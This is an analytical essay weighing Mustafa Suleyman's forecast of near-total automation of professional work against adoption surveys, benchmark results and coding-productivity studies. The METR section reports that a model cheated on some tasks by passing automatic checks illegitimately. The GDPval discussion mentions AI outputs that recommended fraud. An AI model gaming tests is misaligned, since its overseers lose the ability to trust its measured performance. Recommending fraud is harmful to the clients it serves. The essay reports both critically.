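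On the wider question, Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* compiles figures showing that use rose from 17.3% of businesses in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Willison found 40.7% among firms with at least 250 staff. If the overall figure keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a month, it will reach about 32% by August 2027, or about 35% if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. In either case, most American businesses would not be using AI for anything at the deadline, let alone for most of their office work.

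That comparison is somewhat unfair to Suleyman, because the survey gives a roofing company the same weight as a bank. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* describes a Census working paper in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025 and early 2026, but those firms accounted for 32% of employment. But a firm counts as a user however little it uses AI, and about two-thirds of the adopters in the working paper mainly used it to augment tasks.

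Executives report much higher use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms were actively using AI. Differences in the firms surveyed and in the question probably explain much of the gap with the Census figure. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The survey came out in the same month as Suleyman's interview, so it describes firms' use of AI around the time he made his forecast. It seems unlikely that many of those firms had already automated most of any kind of work.

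The "some firms" reading has better support. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. One company assigned an agent to check documents against its approval rules, then cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% (Neely, *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, 2026). It still planned to hire a few reviewers, presumably for cases the agent couldn't settle. At the law firms in the study, junior and senior lawyers went through the AI's first drafts together so that the juniors could learn judgement (Huxiu, *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录*, 2026). Because Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, Neely rightly calls the interviews a signal and not a census.

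### What keeps people in the loop

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compared the tasks that language models could in theory speed up with the tasks people were using Claude for. The theoretical share was 94% in computing and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs, and actual use was far lower. The theoretical share is based on Eloundou and colleagues' test of time saved, so even 94% doesn't mean AI could do the work alone. The report gave authorising drug refills as an example of a task with full theoretical exposure, and listed legal constraints, software requirements and human verification among the possible reasons for the gap.

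Lawyers have the clearest reason to check AI output, because courts can fine them for filing its errors. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but objected that the lawyers had not checked the citations and had then stood by them. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had drafted the brief himself, used ChatGPT to improve it and checked the result with other AI programs, but had not reread it before filing.

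Both cases involved much weaker systems than those of late 2026, but each lawyer had, in effect, fully automated part of the job, and the courts treated that as the offence. A more accurate model would make such a fine less likely, but the lawyer would still have a duty to check its work. AI companies generally disclaim responsibility for their models' errors, so a firm that stops checking takes on all the risk.

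Marketers and project managers face few such rules, but there are practical obstacles to automating their work. An agent can't plan a project if only a manager knows the real deadlines, or draw up a budget if it can't get the figures out of an old accounting system. Anthropic concluded in September 2025 that some firms would need to do costly work on their data before AI could handle complex tasks. In an interview with Lorica (2026), *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs*, Neil Thompson, who directs a research group on technology and the economy at MIT, argues that such fixed costs favour large firms. The Census figures by firm size are consistent with this.

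People who expect rapid automation can treat the gap between capability and use as mere delay, but Bohnsack objects in *The Quiet Displacement* that it may also mean the technology is not reliable enough or that checking it costs too much. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues more broadly in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, because deployment depends on much more than capability. If he is right, a breakthrough in early 2027 could satisfy the "could" reading within Suleyman's window but do little to satisfy the "most firms" reading by August.

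### Whether checking gets cheaper

The natural reply is that people check AI's work because it makes mistakes, so they will stop as the mistakes become rare. A little arithmetic shows when that would happen. Let T be the hours a person needs to do a task, c the hours needed to check the AI's version, p the chance that the AI's version has a serious error, and L the cost, in hours, of an error that nobody catches. If checking finds every error and a person then redoes the task, checking costs c + pT on average. Not checking costs pL. The firm saves by dropping the check when

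p < c / (L − T)

If a legal brief takes ten hours to write and two to check, and an invented citation would cost the firm the equivalent of 1,000 hours in fines and lost clients, the firm should keep checking until serious errors fall below about one brief in 500. For a product description that takes an hour to write and six minutes to check, with a loss of three hours if it is wrong, the threshold is one in 20. As AI became more reliable, firms would therefore stop checking product descriptions long before they stopped checking briefs. To be 95% confident that fewer than one brief in 500 has a serious error, a firm would need to see about 1,500 in a row without one, and it might have to start counting again with each new model.

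A lower c also lowers the threshold, so cheaper checking gives a firm more reason to keep a person in the loop. If reading a summary and clicking "approve" takes only a minute, even a very rare error can make the check worthwhile. Greater reliability strengthens the case for full automation, but easier checking weakens it unless a machine takes over the checking too.

The usage data only partly support the reply. In Anthropic's September 2025 figures, the share of conversations in which users handed Claude a complete task rose from 27% to 39%, as one would expect if trust grew with reliability. But augmentation then recovered to slightly more than half, even as the models kept improving. Anthropic also found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were less likely than newer users to hand over whole tasks and more likely to work through them in stages. These users may have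 differed from the start, since early adopters tend to bring harder work.

Whether people delegate a task seems to depend on how hard the result is to check. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. According to OwnYourAI's summary, they tended to give Claude work that was easy to verify, low-stakes or boring. Winsome Marketing quoted a mathematician from another set of Anthropic interviews, who said that with the time spent on verification "it basically ends up being the same time".

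Anthropic's own use of agents shows what may happen as they take on more work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Reading everything the agents produced would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that managing agents grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, and that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. That 80% is less striking than it sounds because it includes time when the user was away, such as at lunch. Anthropic sells these agents and was reportedly preparing to list its shares. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) notes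 that outside researchers had questioned the study's motives and framing.

If the figures are roughly right, people there check less of each agent's work but spend more of their time checking overall. They have begun building tools to monitor the agents instead of reading everything. Other firms could do the same, and so automate a task without deciding to. For example, a lawyer might at first read every contract the AI reviews, and a year later read only one in ten. The review of the other nine would then be fully automated.

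## Human-level performance on professional tasks

By December 2026 researchers had many tests of whether AI does professional work as well as people do, and the results looked contradictory. Leading models matched or beat an experienced professional in about 85% of comparisons on one test, but the best model got only 21% of legal tasks completely right on another. Human-level performance means output judged at least as good as a competent professional's on the same task, so the results depend heavily on who judges the work and what they count as a failure.

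### Three ways to judge the work

In a blind comparison, an AI system and a lawyer might each review the same supply contract, and a second lawyer then picks the better review without knowing who wrote which. This suits work with no single right answer, because the judge can weigh clarity and emphasis along with accuracy. The result overstates AI's ability if a fluent, well-presented review wins despite an invented clause that the judge didn't notice. An AI review that was good enough to send to a client still counts as a loss if the lawyer's was slightly better, which understates AI's ability.

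A rubric for grading a contract review lists the points a good review must cover, such as the notice period and the cap on liability. A grader, now often another AI model, checks off each point. If the score is the share of points covered, a review that covers 18 of 20 gets 90%, even if the two it missed would have stopped the client from signing. If passing requires all 20, a review as good as most lawyers would write may fail. The human-level score is unknown unless lawyers take the same test.

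The third method is to ask whether a paying client would accept the work. This is closest to how professionals earn a living, but clients make mistakes too. A client may accept a contract review and discover an error in it two years later in a dispute. The test can also be too harsh on AI, because a real client who disliked the first version would usually send it back with comments.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known blind comparison of professional work by people and AI. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations from nine large sectors of the American economy, including lawyers, accountants and project management specialists, but no marketing jobs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet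 or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled versions by people and by AI, spending more than an hour on each comparison on average.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied against professionals 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, and both models are now several releases old. A professional compared with an equally skilled one would win or tie only a little more than half the time. So on this test AI has already passed human level, well before Suleyman's deadline.

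The test is easier than the job in some respects. Each request states exactly what is wanted and comes with the necessary files. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires talking to people, using a company's own software or knowing things nobody has written down. When they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that GPT-5 had to work out where to find the data and how to present it, it did worse. Models' win rates were also highest on tasks that take a person under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

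Estimates of that length differ widely. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a median of five hours for the 220 tasks. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which compares the value of AI's work with the energy it uses, puts the GDPval median at 2.34 hours. It also adds 83 new tasks from Snorkel AI, a data company, with a median of four hours and six reference files each instead of one.

A win rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are, so Patwardhan and colleagues had experts grade a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and in 23% of ratings the second expert preferred the AI's version. But about 29% of ratings called the work unfit for use or worse, including about 3% that called it catastrophic, for example because it recommended fraud. If GPT-5.5's losses were equally severe, about one in 23 pieces of its work would be unusable and one in 220 catastrophic.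 Based on the checking costs calculated earlier, that would be just good enough for a firm to stop checking product descriptions, but not nearly good enough for it to stop checking legal briefs.

The original scores may also have understated AI's abilities. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, and black squares appeared in more than half of the PDFs it made. Telling it to check its own pages removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points, without any change to the model.

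Scores on GDPval's public tasks may now overstate the ability of newer models. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to write test and training tasks for AI developers, extended GDPval with tasks that it had kept private. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the original set and 62.9% on the extended one, while Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and 61.8%. The new tasks may be harder, but Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score of the five leading models on the public tasks and the highest on the private ones, which hints that some of the other models had been trained on the public tasks or similar ones.

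Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks many newer models on OpenAI's tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. The benchmark compares models only with one another, so even the top-ranked model could perform worse than every professional.

GDPval also shows that most of AI's speed advantage disappears when an expert checks the work. Experts took an average of 404 minutes per task in the public set, and GPT-5 was about 90 times faster. If an expert reviewed each result, which took 109 minutes on average, and redid the failures from scratch, the speedup would fall to 1.12 times. With the same times and GPT-5.5's score of 84.9%, it would be about 2.3 times. Even a model that never lost would be less than four times as fast as the expert, because someone would still have to review every result.

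### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a client would accept an AI agent's work. It uses 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork. The projects include video, product design, architecture, games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours. The agent gets the original brief and files. Three evaluators, none of them an actual client, compare its work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work.

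In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects and would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Evaluators marked about 46% of the AI deliverables as poor quality, 36% as incomplete and 18% as containing corrupted files. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that the model completed 41.3% of these projects. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 21.3%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1, released only two months earlier, 17.9%. The best agent is therefore less than nine percentage points short of completing most of the projects. Fable's score more than doubled in two months, so the best agent seems quite likely to pass 50% before August 2027.

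That would be a remarkable result, but it would be weaker evidence about Suleyman's four professions than the name of the index suggests. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve working in a team or dealing with the client, and much of what remains is visual. An agent that fails at animation could still be excellent at accounting. The human standard is also unusually high, because the freelancers supplied finished samples of past work and presumably picked good ones. A randomly chosen freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fall short of it.

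Evaluators may, however, become too lenient. They took 11.4 minutes on average to decide, which is enough to spot a corrupted video but perhaps not to find a wrong formula in a financial model. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time in 2025, but Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI's work became more complex.

### APEX

Mercor's AI Productivity Index (APEX) tests use rubrics to grade work. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced 480 tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Each task is set in a simulated project with files and office software, where the agent has to find what it needs. An AI judge marks the result against an expert's rubric. The strictest measure, Pass@1, is the share of tasks on which the agent meets every criterion at the first attempt.

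In January 2026, the best Pass@1 score, the share of tasks completed perfectly on the first attempt, was 24.0%, by Gemini 3 Flash. Later that year, Mercor reported 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now lists top scores of 95.3% for consulting, 86.9% for banking and 76.7% for law, apparently on the same measure. By that standard, AI can already do most of the tasks in this test.

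Some of the rise has other causes. Mercor (2026) revised the test in September, changed the tasks' specifications and software, and stopped rewarding noncommittal answers. The current version has 240 tasks, so the January and November scores aren't comparable. Vidgen and colleagues had also published all 480 original tasks with their rubrics and expert answers, and newer models may have been trained on them. Mercor also sells AI developers more than 50,000 other tasks written by the same network of experts. Training on those would give a model real skill, but perhaps more at Mercor's kind of task than at the job.

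Scores are lower in a separate run, Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, where Qwen4 Max scores highest at 59.1% and the next-best score is 47.1%. The two leaderboards cover different sets of models and use different setups, which may explain part of the difference.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be before AI fails at it. The length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

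1. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's chance of success as the tasks get longer.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The model may finish in ten minutes, so the horizon measures how difficult a task it can complete, not how long it can work alone.

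The length of task a model can handle depends on the success rate required, and METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. Suppose a model's 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is one hour. An employer who could accept failure half the time might give the model a day's work, but one who could accept only one failure in five would have to limit it to tasks of about an hour.

During 2026, models began to exceed the 16-hour time horizon above which METR considers its measurements unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take people that long. GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated on some tasks, passing the automatic checks in ways METR did not accept. Its horizon is about 11 hours if the cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR ignores those attempts and more than 270 hours if they count as success. METR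 considers none of these figures robust.

METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. The people whose completion times METR used as the benchmark knew nothing about the project beforehand, much like new employees. Someone who had worked on the same system for years would be faster, so an eight-hour horizon may correspond to much less than a day of that person's work. METR found similarly rapid growth in other fields, but from different starting points. Its measurements are therefore good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but weak evidence about whether it can do a particular accountant's or lawyer's job.

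### Law

Of the four occupations, law has the most demanding test. The legal AI company Harvey wrote the Legal Agent Benchmark, and Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* runs it on 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. In one public example, the agent reads the contracts of a company for sale, finds every clause that a change of owner would trigger, and writes a report for the team handling the deal.

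An agent gets credit only if it meets every criterion. Mercor's *Harvey LAB* describes a task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues, and explains that the grading is strict because missing one material issue in a memo can change the economics of a deal. Since November 2026, the leading entries have included models that OpenAI released that month. Artificial Analysis also gives no credit for work with a material hallucination, meaning an unsupported statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point.

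| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Tasks completely right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria and would have ranked first if models were scored simply by the percentage of criteria met. But its work contained more than one serious fabrication per task, roughly the kind of error courts have been fining lawyers for. The best OpenAI model had one in about 33 tasks. That is a large improvement, and it means the most common failure is now leaving something out.

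Other versions of the test give somewhat different results. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a top score of 27.4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. Vals AI, which runs a third version, warns that its results are not comparable with those of Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2% when Artificial Analysis launched its version, but the scoring has changed since.

These scores show that a client who relied on the AI's work alone would usually get something incomplete. They don't show that AI is worse than a lawyer, because the leaderboards rank only AI models. A competent associate working alone might also miss one point in 57, which is one reason firms have partners read associates' work. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that legal AI is of limited use on its own until it reaches a threshold of dependability, which is hard to define, and becomes immensely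 powerful above it. The article also cites Agents' Last Exam, a test covering 55 professional fields, including some legal work. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on it, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Results look much better on the corporate lawyers' tasks in APEX-Agents. In Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents*, GPT-6 Astra got 73.4% of them completely right and met 88.9% of the criteria on average. In Artificial Analysis' test of Harvey's tasks, the same model met slightly more of the criteria, 90.6%, but got only 8.6% of the tasks completely right. The most likely explanation is that Harvey's tasks have many more criteria each, so there are more chances to miss one.

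### Accounting

GDPval provides little evidence about how well AI does accountants' work. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) notes that only five of its 220 public tasks are for accountants and auditors, and none covers everyday bookkeeping or the month-end close. In a close, an accountant matches the company's records to its bank statements, corrects missing or misplaced entries and produces final figures for the month.

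Mercor and the finance software company Ramp built APEX-Accounting to test that work. Accountants designed ten simulated companies, each with deliberately incomplete records and books that stop at the end of a month. At launch, Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reported that Claude Fable 5 scored highest, meeting 56.4% of the criteria on a typical attempt. Mercor thought the more important result was "how rarely any model succeeds consistently". Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now lists a top score of 71.5% on a revised set of 100 tasks.

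If 71.5% is still a share of criteria, an agent could get about that score without finishing a single close, by meeting 11 of the roughly 15 criteria in every task. Mistakes also do more damage in accounts than in most documents. One invoice posted to the wrong month makes two months' profits wrong, and the next month's close starts from those figures. On this evidence AI can do much of a bookkeeper's work, but a person still needs to read its accounts before they go out. The test doesn't cover auditing or tax advice, so it can't show how well AI does accountants' work in general.

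### Project management and marketing

None of the main tests measures project management well. GDPval includes project management specialists, but only five of its public tasks cover their work. Like all GDPval tasks, these end in a finished product such as a document, so they leave out the work of getting colleagues to agree to a plan. The Remote Labor Index excludes project management because it requires a team.

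Some general tests of office work cover parts of a project manager's job. AutomationBench gives agents tasks in simulated business software, which are close to a project manager's daily record-keeping. In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%. Fable 5.2 earned 66.1% of the marks on AA-Briefcase, a test of longer assignments that end in memos, spreadsheets and presentations. Neither test measures whether AI could get a late project back on schedule.

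Benchmarks don't cover marketing much better. The Remote Labor Index includes some marketing work, and as early as 2025 AI matched freelancers on a few advertisements and logos. The index leaves out search engine optimisation, which means getting a website to rank higher in search results, because an evaluator would have to wait for the outcome. This is a serious omission because marketing is meant to produce such outcomes, and a panel may prefer a slogan that doesn't sell anything.

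In principle, marketing would be the easiest of the four to test properly. A company could randomly show customers either an advertisement made by AI or one made by its agency, then compare sales instead of relying on a judge's opinion. This would work better for online advertisements than for a brand that takes ten years to build. Until researchers publish such results for whole campaigns, there is no good basis for saying whether AI has reached human level in marketing.

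### Why the tests disagree

One reason is that the benchmarks differ in how much of the work people do before the test begins. In GDPval, a professional has already defined the task, gathered the files and described the finished product. In APEX-Agents, the agent has to search a whole project for the relevant facts. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a paper about an AI agent for complex work, similarly describes GDPval as emphasising the quality of a finished product and APEX-Agents as emphasising sustained work under strict criteria for completion. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results are substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a computer tests it.

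Which model ranks first can even depend on how the work is judged. Claude Fable 5.2 met more of the criteria in AA-Briefcase than Opus 5.5 (66.1% against 61.2%), but Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo score (1,800 against 1,785). The Elo gap is small enough to be chance, but meeting more criteria evidently doesn't always produce work that readers prefer.

Tests also differ in how they score a single serious error. A blind comparison counts a loss the same whether the cause was a clumsy layout or a fabricated court case, while the legal test gives no credit if either error makes the answer miss a criterion. Which approach is fairer depends on the task. Average quality matters most for draft slogans, because a marketer can discard the bad ones, but an accountant has to get every payroll right.

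Finally, most headline scores come from a single attempt, so they don't show whether an agent that completes 82.4% of tasks fails on the same ones every time or fails at random. If the failures are random, its chance of doing a particular weekly task correctly eight weeks in a row is only about 21%. An employer could give a person the tasks that the agent always fails, but would need someone to check all of its work if the failures were random.

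### How small errors add up

In work with many steps, small chances of error multiply, as in the O-ring model. Suppose an agent closes a company's books in 20 steps and gets each step right 95% of the time. If one mistake spoils the result, the chance that the whole close is right is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The agent gets each step right 95% of the time, but nearly two out of three closes are wrong. To get 95% of closes right, it would need to get about 99.74% of steps right, or make one error in about 390 steps.

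This calculation assumes that nobody catches the errors, but bookkeeping has built-in checks. If the ledger and the bank statement don't match, the agent can tell that something is wrong and look for the error. If it fixes nine errors out of ten before they do any harm, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the whole close comes out right about 90% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures of 2025 to agents that could not verify and correct their own work. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 does verify its work, which may partly explain its much higher score. A person can catch the errors instead, but then the task is not fully automated.

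The calculation also assumes that errors fall at random, but in practice they cluster. METR gave a GPT-5 agent tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Errors also seem to cluster in the legal test. If Astra for Law 6.2 had an independent 94.4% chance of meeting each criterion, it would get a task with 57 criteria completely right about 4% of the time. It actually got 20.8% of the test's tasks completely right, although tasks with fewer criteria would account for some of the difference.

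Clustering of errors can make a large difference to an accounting firm. If a firm has 19 clients with tidy records and one with disorganized records, an agent that gets every step right for the first 19 and every step wrong for the other is still 95% reliable per step. But it closes 19 of the 20 sets of books correctly, instead of the roughly seven expected if its errors fell at random. The firm can leave those 19 to the agent if it can tell in advance which client has the disorganized records. Otherwise, an accountant has to check all 20.

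## The argument from computing power and from software engineering

Test scores from late 2026 can't show what AI will be able to do by August 2027. For that, Suleyman relied on two trends: the growth of computing power and the spread of AI through software engineering. He never set them out as a formal argument, but his remarks in February and afterwards amount to something like this:

1. For 15 years, more computing power has steadily brought better AI.
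2. Much more computing power is on its way.
3. AI has already changed software engineering.
4. Other professions resemble software engineering closely enough to follow it.
5. So AI will fully automate most professional tasks by August 2027.

The conclusion adds full automation and a deadline, neither of which is in the four premises. Someone could accept all the premises and still expect lawyers to be checking AI's drafts in 2030.

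### A trillion-fold and a thousand-fold

Suleyman (2026) gave his figures in more detail in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, two months after the interview. Developers measure training computation in floating-point operations, each a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. By his count, training early deep learning models took about 10^14 operations in 2010, and training the largest models of 2025 took more than 10^26. This is the trillion-fold increase, equivalent to growth of about 6.3 times a year.

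Independent estimates are lower. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research institute Epoch AI estimate that training compute has grown by a factor of four to five a year since the early 2010s, which compounds to between one billion and 30 billion over 15 years. Much of the gap seems to come from the starting point. AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 operations to train. Counting from AlexNet gives a 200-million-fold increase in 13 years, or a little over fourfold a year. But the argument is about as strong with a billionfold increase as with a trillionfold one, because both are extraordinary.

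Faster chips explain only part of the growth. In Suleyman's figures, Nvidia's leading chip went from 312 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 2,250 trillion in 2024, or about 1.6 times a year. Most of the rest came from using more chips. AlexNet trained on two, and Suleyman says clusters of hundreds of thousands are now normal. The trend therefore depends on companies continuing to spend and finding enough electricity. Suleyman accepts that electricity is a constraint, but points out that solar power and batteries have become far cheaper. Electricity is a bigger problem for his hopes for 2030 than for his August 2027 forecast, because the models of mid-2027 will mostly train in data centres that already exist or are nearly finished.

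The forecast thousand-fold increase is in a different unit from the past increase, although the February interview made the two figures sound like the same quantity. In the essay, the forecast is for "effective compute" by the end of 2028, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Epoch AI's growth rate would give 64 to 125 times as much raw computation in three years. Suleyman also cites research showing that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which multiplies the total by about 23. The combined increase is roughly 1,400 to 2,800 times, so a thousand is plausible and even a little low. As a forecast of raw computation, though, it would be 8 to 16 times too high.

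### What more computing power buys

In June, Suleyman told Patel on Decoder that AI was making "log-linear" progress, meaning that each tenfold increase in computation produces the same gain on benchmarks. This is a more modest claim than the one in his April essay, that AI "is not linear. It is exponential." Suppose a test score rises by ten points for every tenfold increase in computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, at tenfold a year, as a thousand-fold increase in three years implies, the score rises only linearly, by ten points a year.

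Over the 18 months of the forecast, the same rate gives about 32 times as much effective compute, or 15 points on the imaginary test. That could be enough for a system that scores 80 and needs 90, but of little use to one that scores 40. The trend in computing power can't show which case applies to an accountant's work.

Suleyman's later statements point to a date well after the one he forecast in February for full automation. He told Patel that "the next few orders of magnitude" of computing power would probably bring AI level with people on many more tasks. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and at his rate three of them would take until about 2029. In the April essay, he linked the build-up he expected by 2028 and 2030 to "near human-level agents", which he called "semi-autonomous".

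### What happened to programmers

Suleyman was right that many engineers now use AI for most of their code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the economics of software, counted 16.46 million public commits (saved sets of changes to a program) credited to an AI tool in September 2026, nearly 20 times the figure of a year earlier. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that coding agents were already ubiquitous in its sample of new projects. It is harder to say how much more software this has produced, and three sets of studies give rather different answers.

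The oldest study is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed AI on some tasks and banned it on others. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average. Two days after Suleyman's interview appeared, Angelo cited the slowdown as a reason to doubt the forecast.

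Eleven days after that, METR (2026) published a follow-up using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks now took the original group 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates a speedup of about 20% after allowing for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

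People who use the tools report far bigger gains. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. They expected their work to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, which is within Suleyman's forecast window. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged the effect in 2025, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

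*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it joins the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company hit the target in the tenth month. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level as they used it more, so some of the doubling may have had other causes.

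The gain at this company wasn't clearly larger after any of three major model releases, so better models did not promptly lead to more output. The gain also barely appeared in older code, and a firm whose accounts run on software from 2005 might find the same. Because this company was keen on AI and put no limit on how much of it engineers could use, He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect.

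Much of the extra work fell to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than people did, and the people who still reviewed code increasingly approved it without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence that lighter checking did no immediate harm.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the broadest of the studies. It combines the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, which came from Microsoft according to Quartz (2026), and compares AI users with similar developers. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work alone. But MIT Sloan reports that the same developers started only 50% more projects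 and published 30% more releases. Quartz and LeadDev report a 20% rise in releases and a 741% rise in lines of code. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

They explain the shrinking gains by human bottlenecks, and estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. At a very high value, either could stand in for the other. Giving them equal weight, purely for illustration, an elasticity of 0.25 means

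Y = (½A^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where Y is output, A is AI's contribution and H is human effort, all starting at 1. If A rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by 24%. If A rises a hundredfold, output rises by 26%, and it can never rise further while H stays the same. Programmers who can produce any amount of code still have to decide what to build, check that it works and release it.

Suleyman could fairly reply that full automation means removing H, and that the formula only describes firms that haven't done so yet. The spread of automated review is a step toward removing it. But *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no reliable jump in commits when open-source projects adopted AI, which suggests that even the increase in activity isn't universal.

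### How far the precedent reaches

At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI's share of pull requests rose from near zero to about 90%, with most of the rise in under a year. If a law firm followed the same path, it could go from contracts written by lawyers to contracts drafted by AI well within Suleyman's 18 months. The software example is good evidence that a willing firm can change this fast.

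Software engineering is weaker evidence for full automation, because programming hasn't been fully automated either. People at the company still set the work and approved much of the result. Narayanan observes that many teams now have AI writing nearly all their code, but that they still need engineers, ship only moderately faster and have no clear improvement to show their users. He expects people to keep the "interstitial" work between tasks that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. If other professions match software engineering by August 2027, AI might do most of their drafting, but a person would still check a good deal of it. That would be a huge change to office work but would fall short of Suleyman's forecast.

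### Code runs and legal arguments don't

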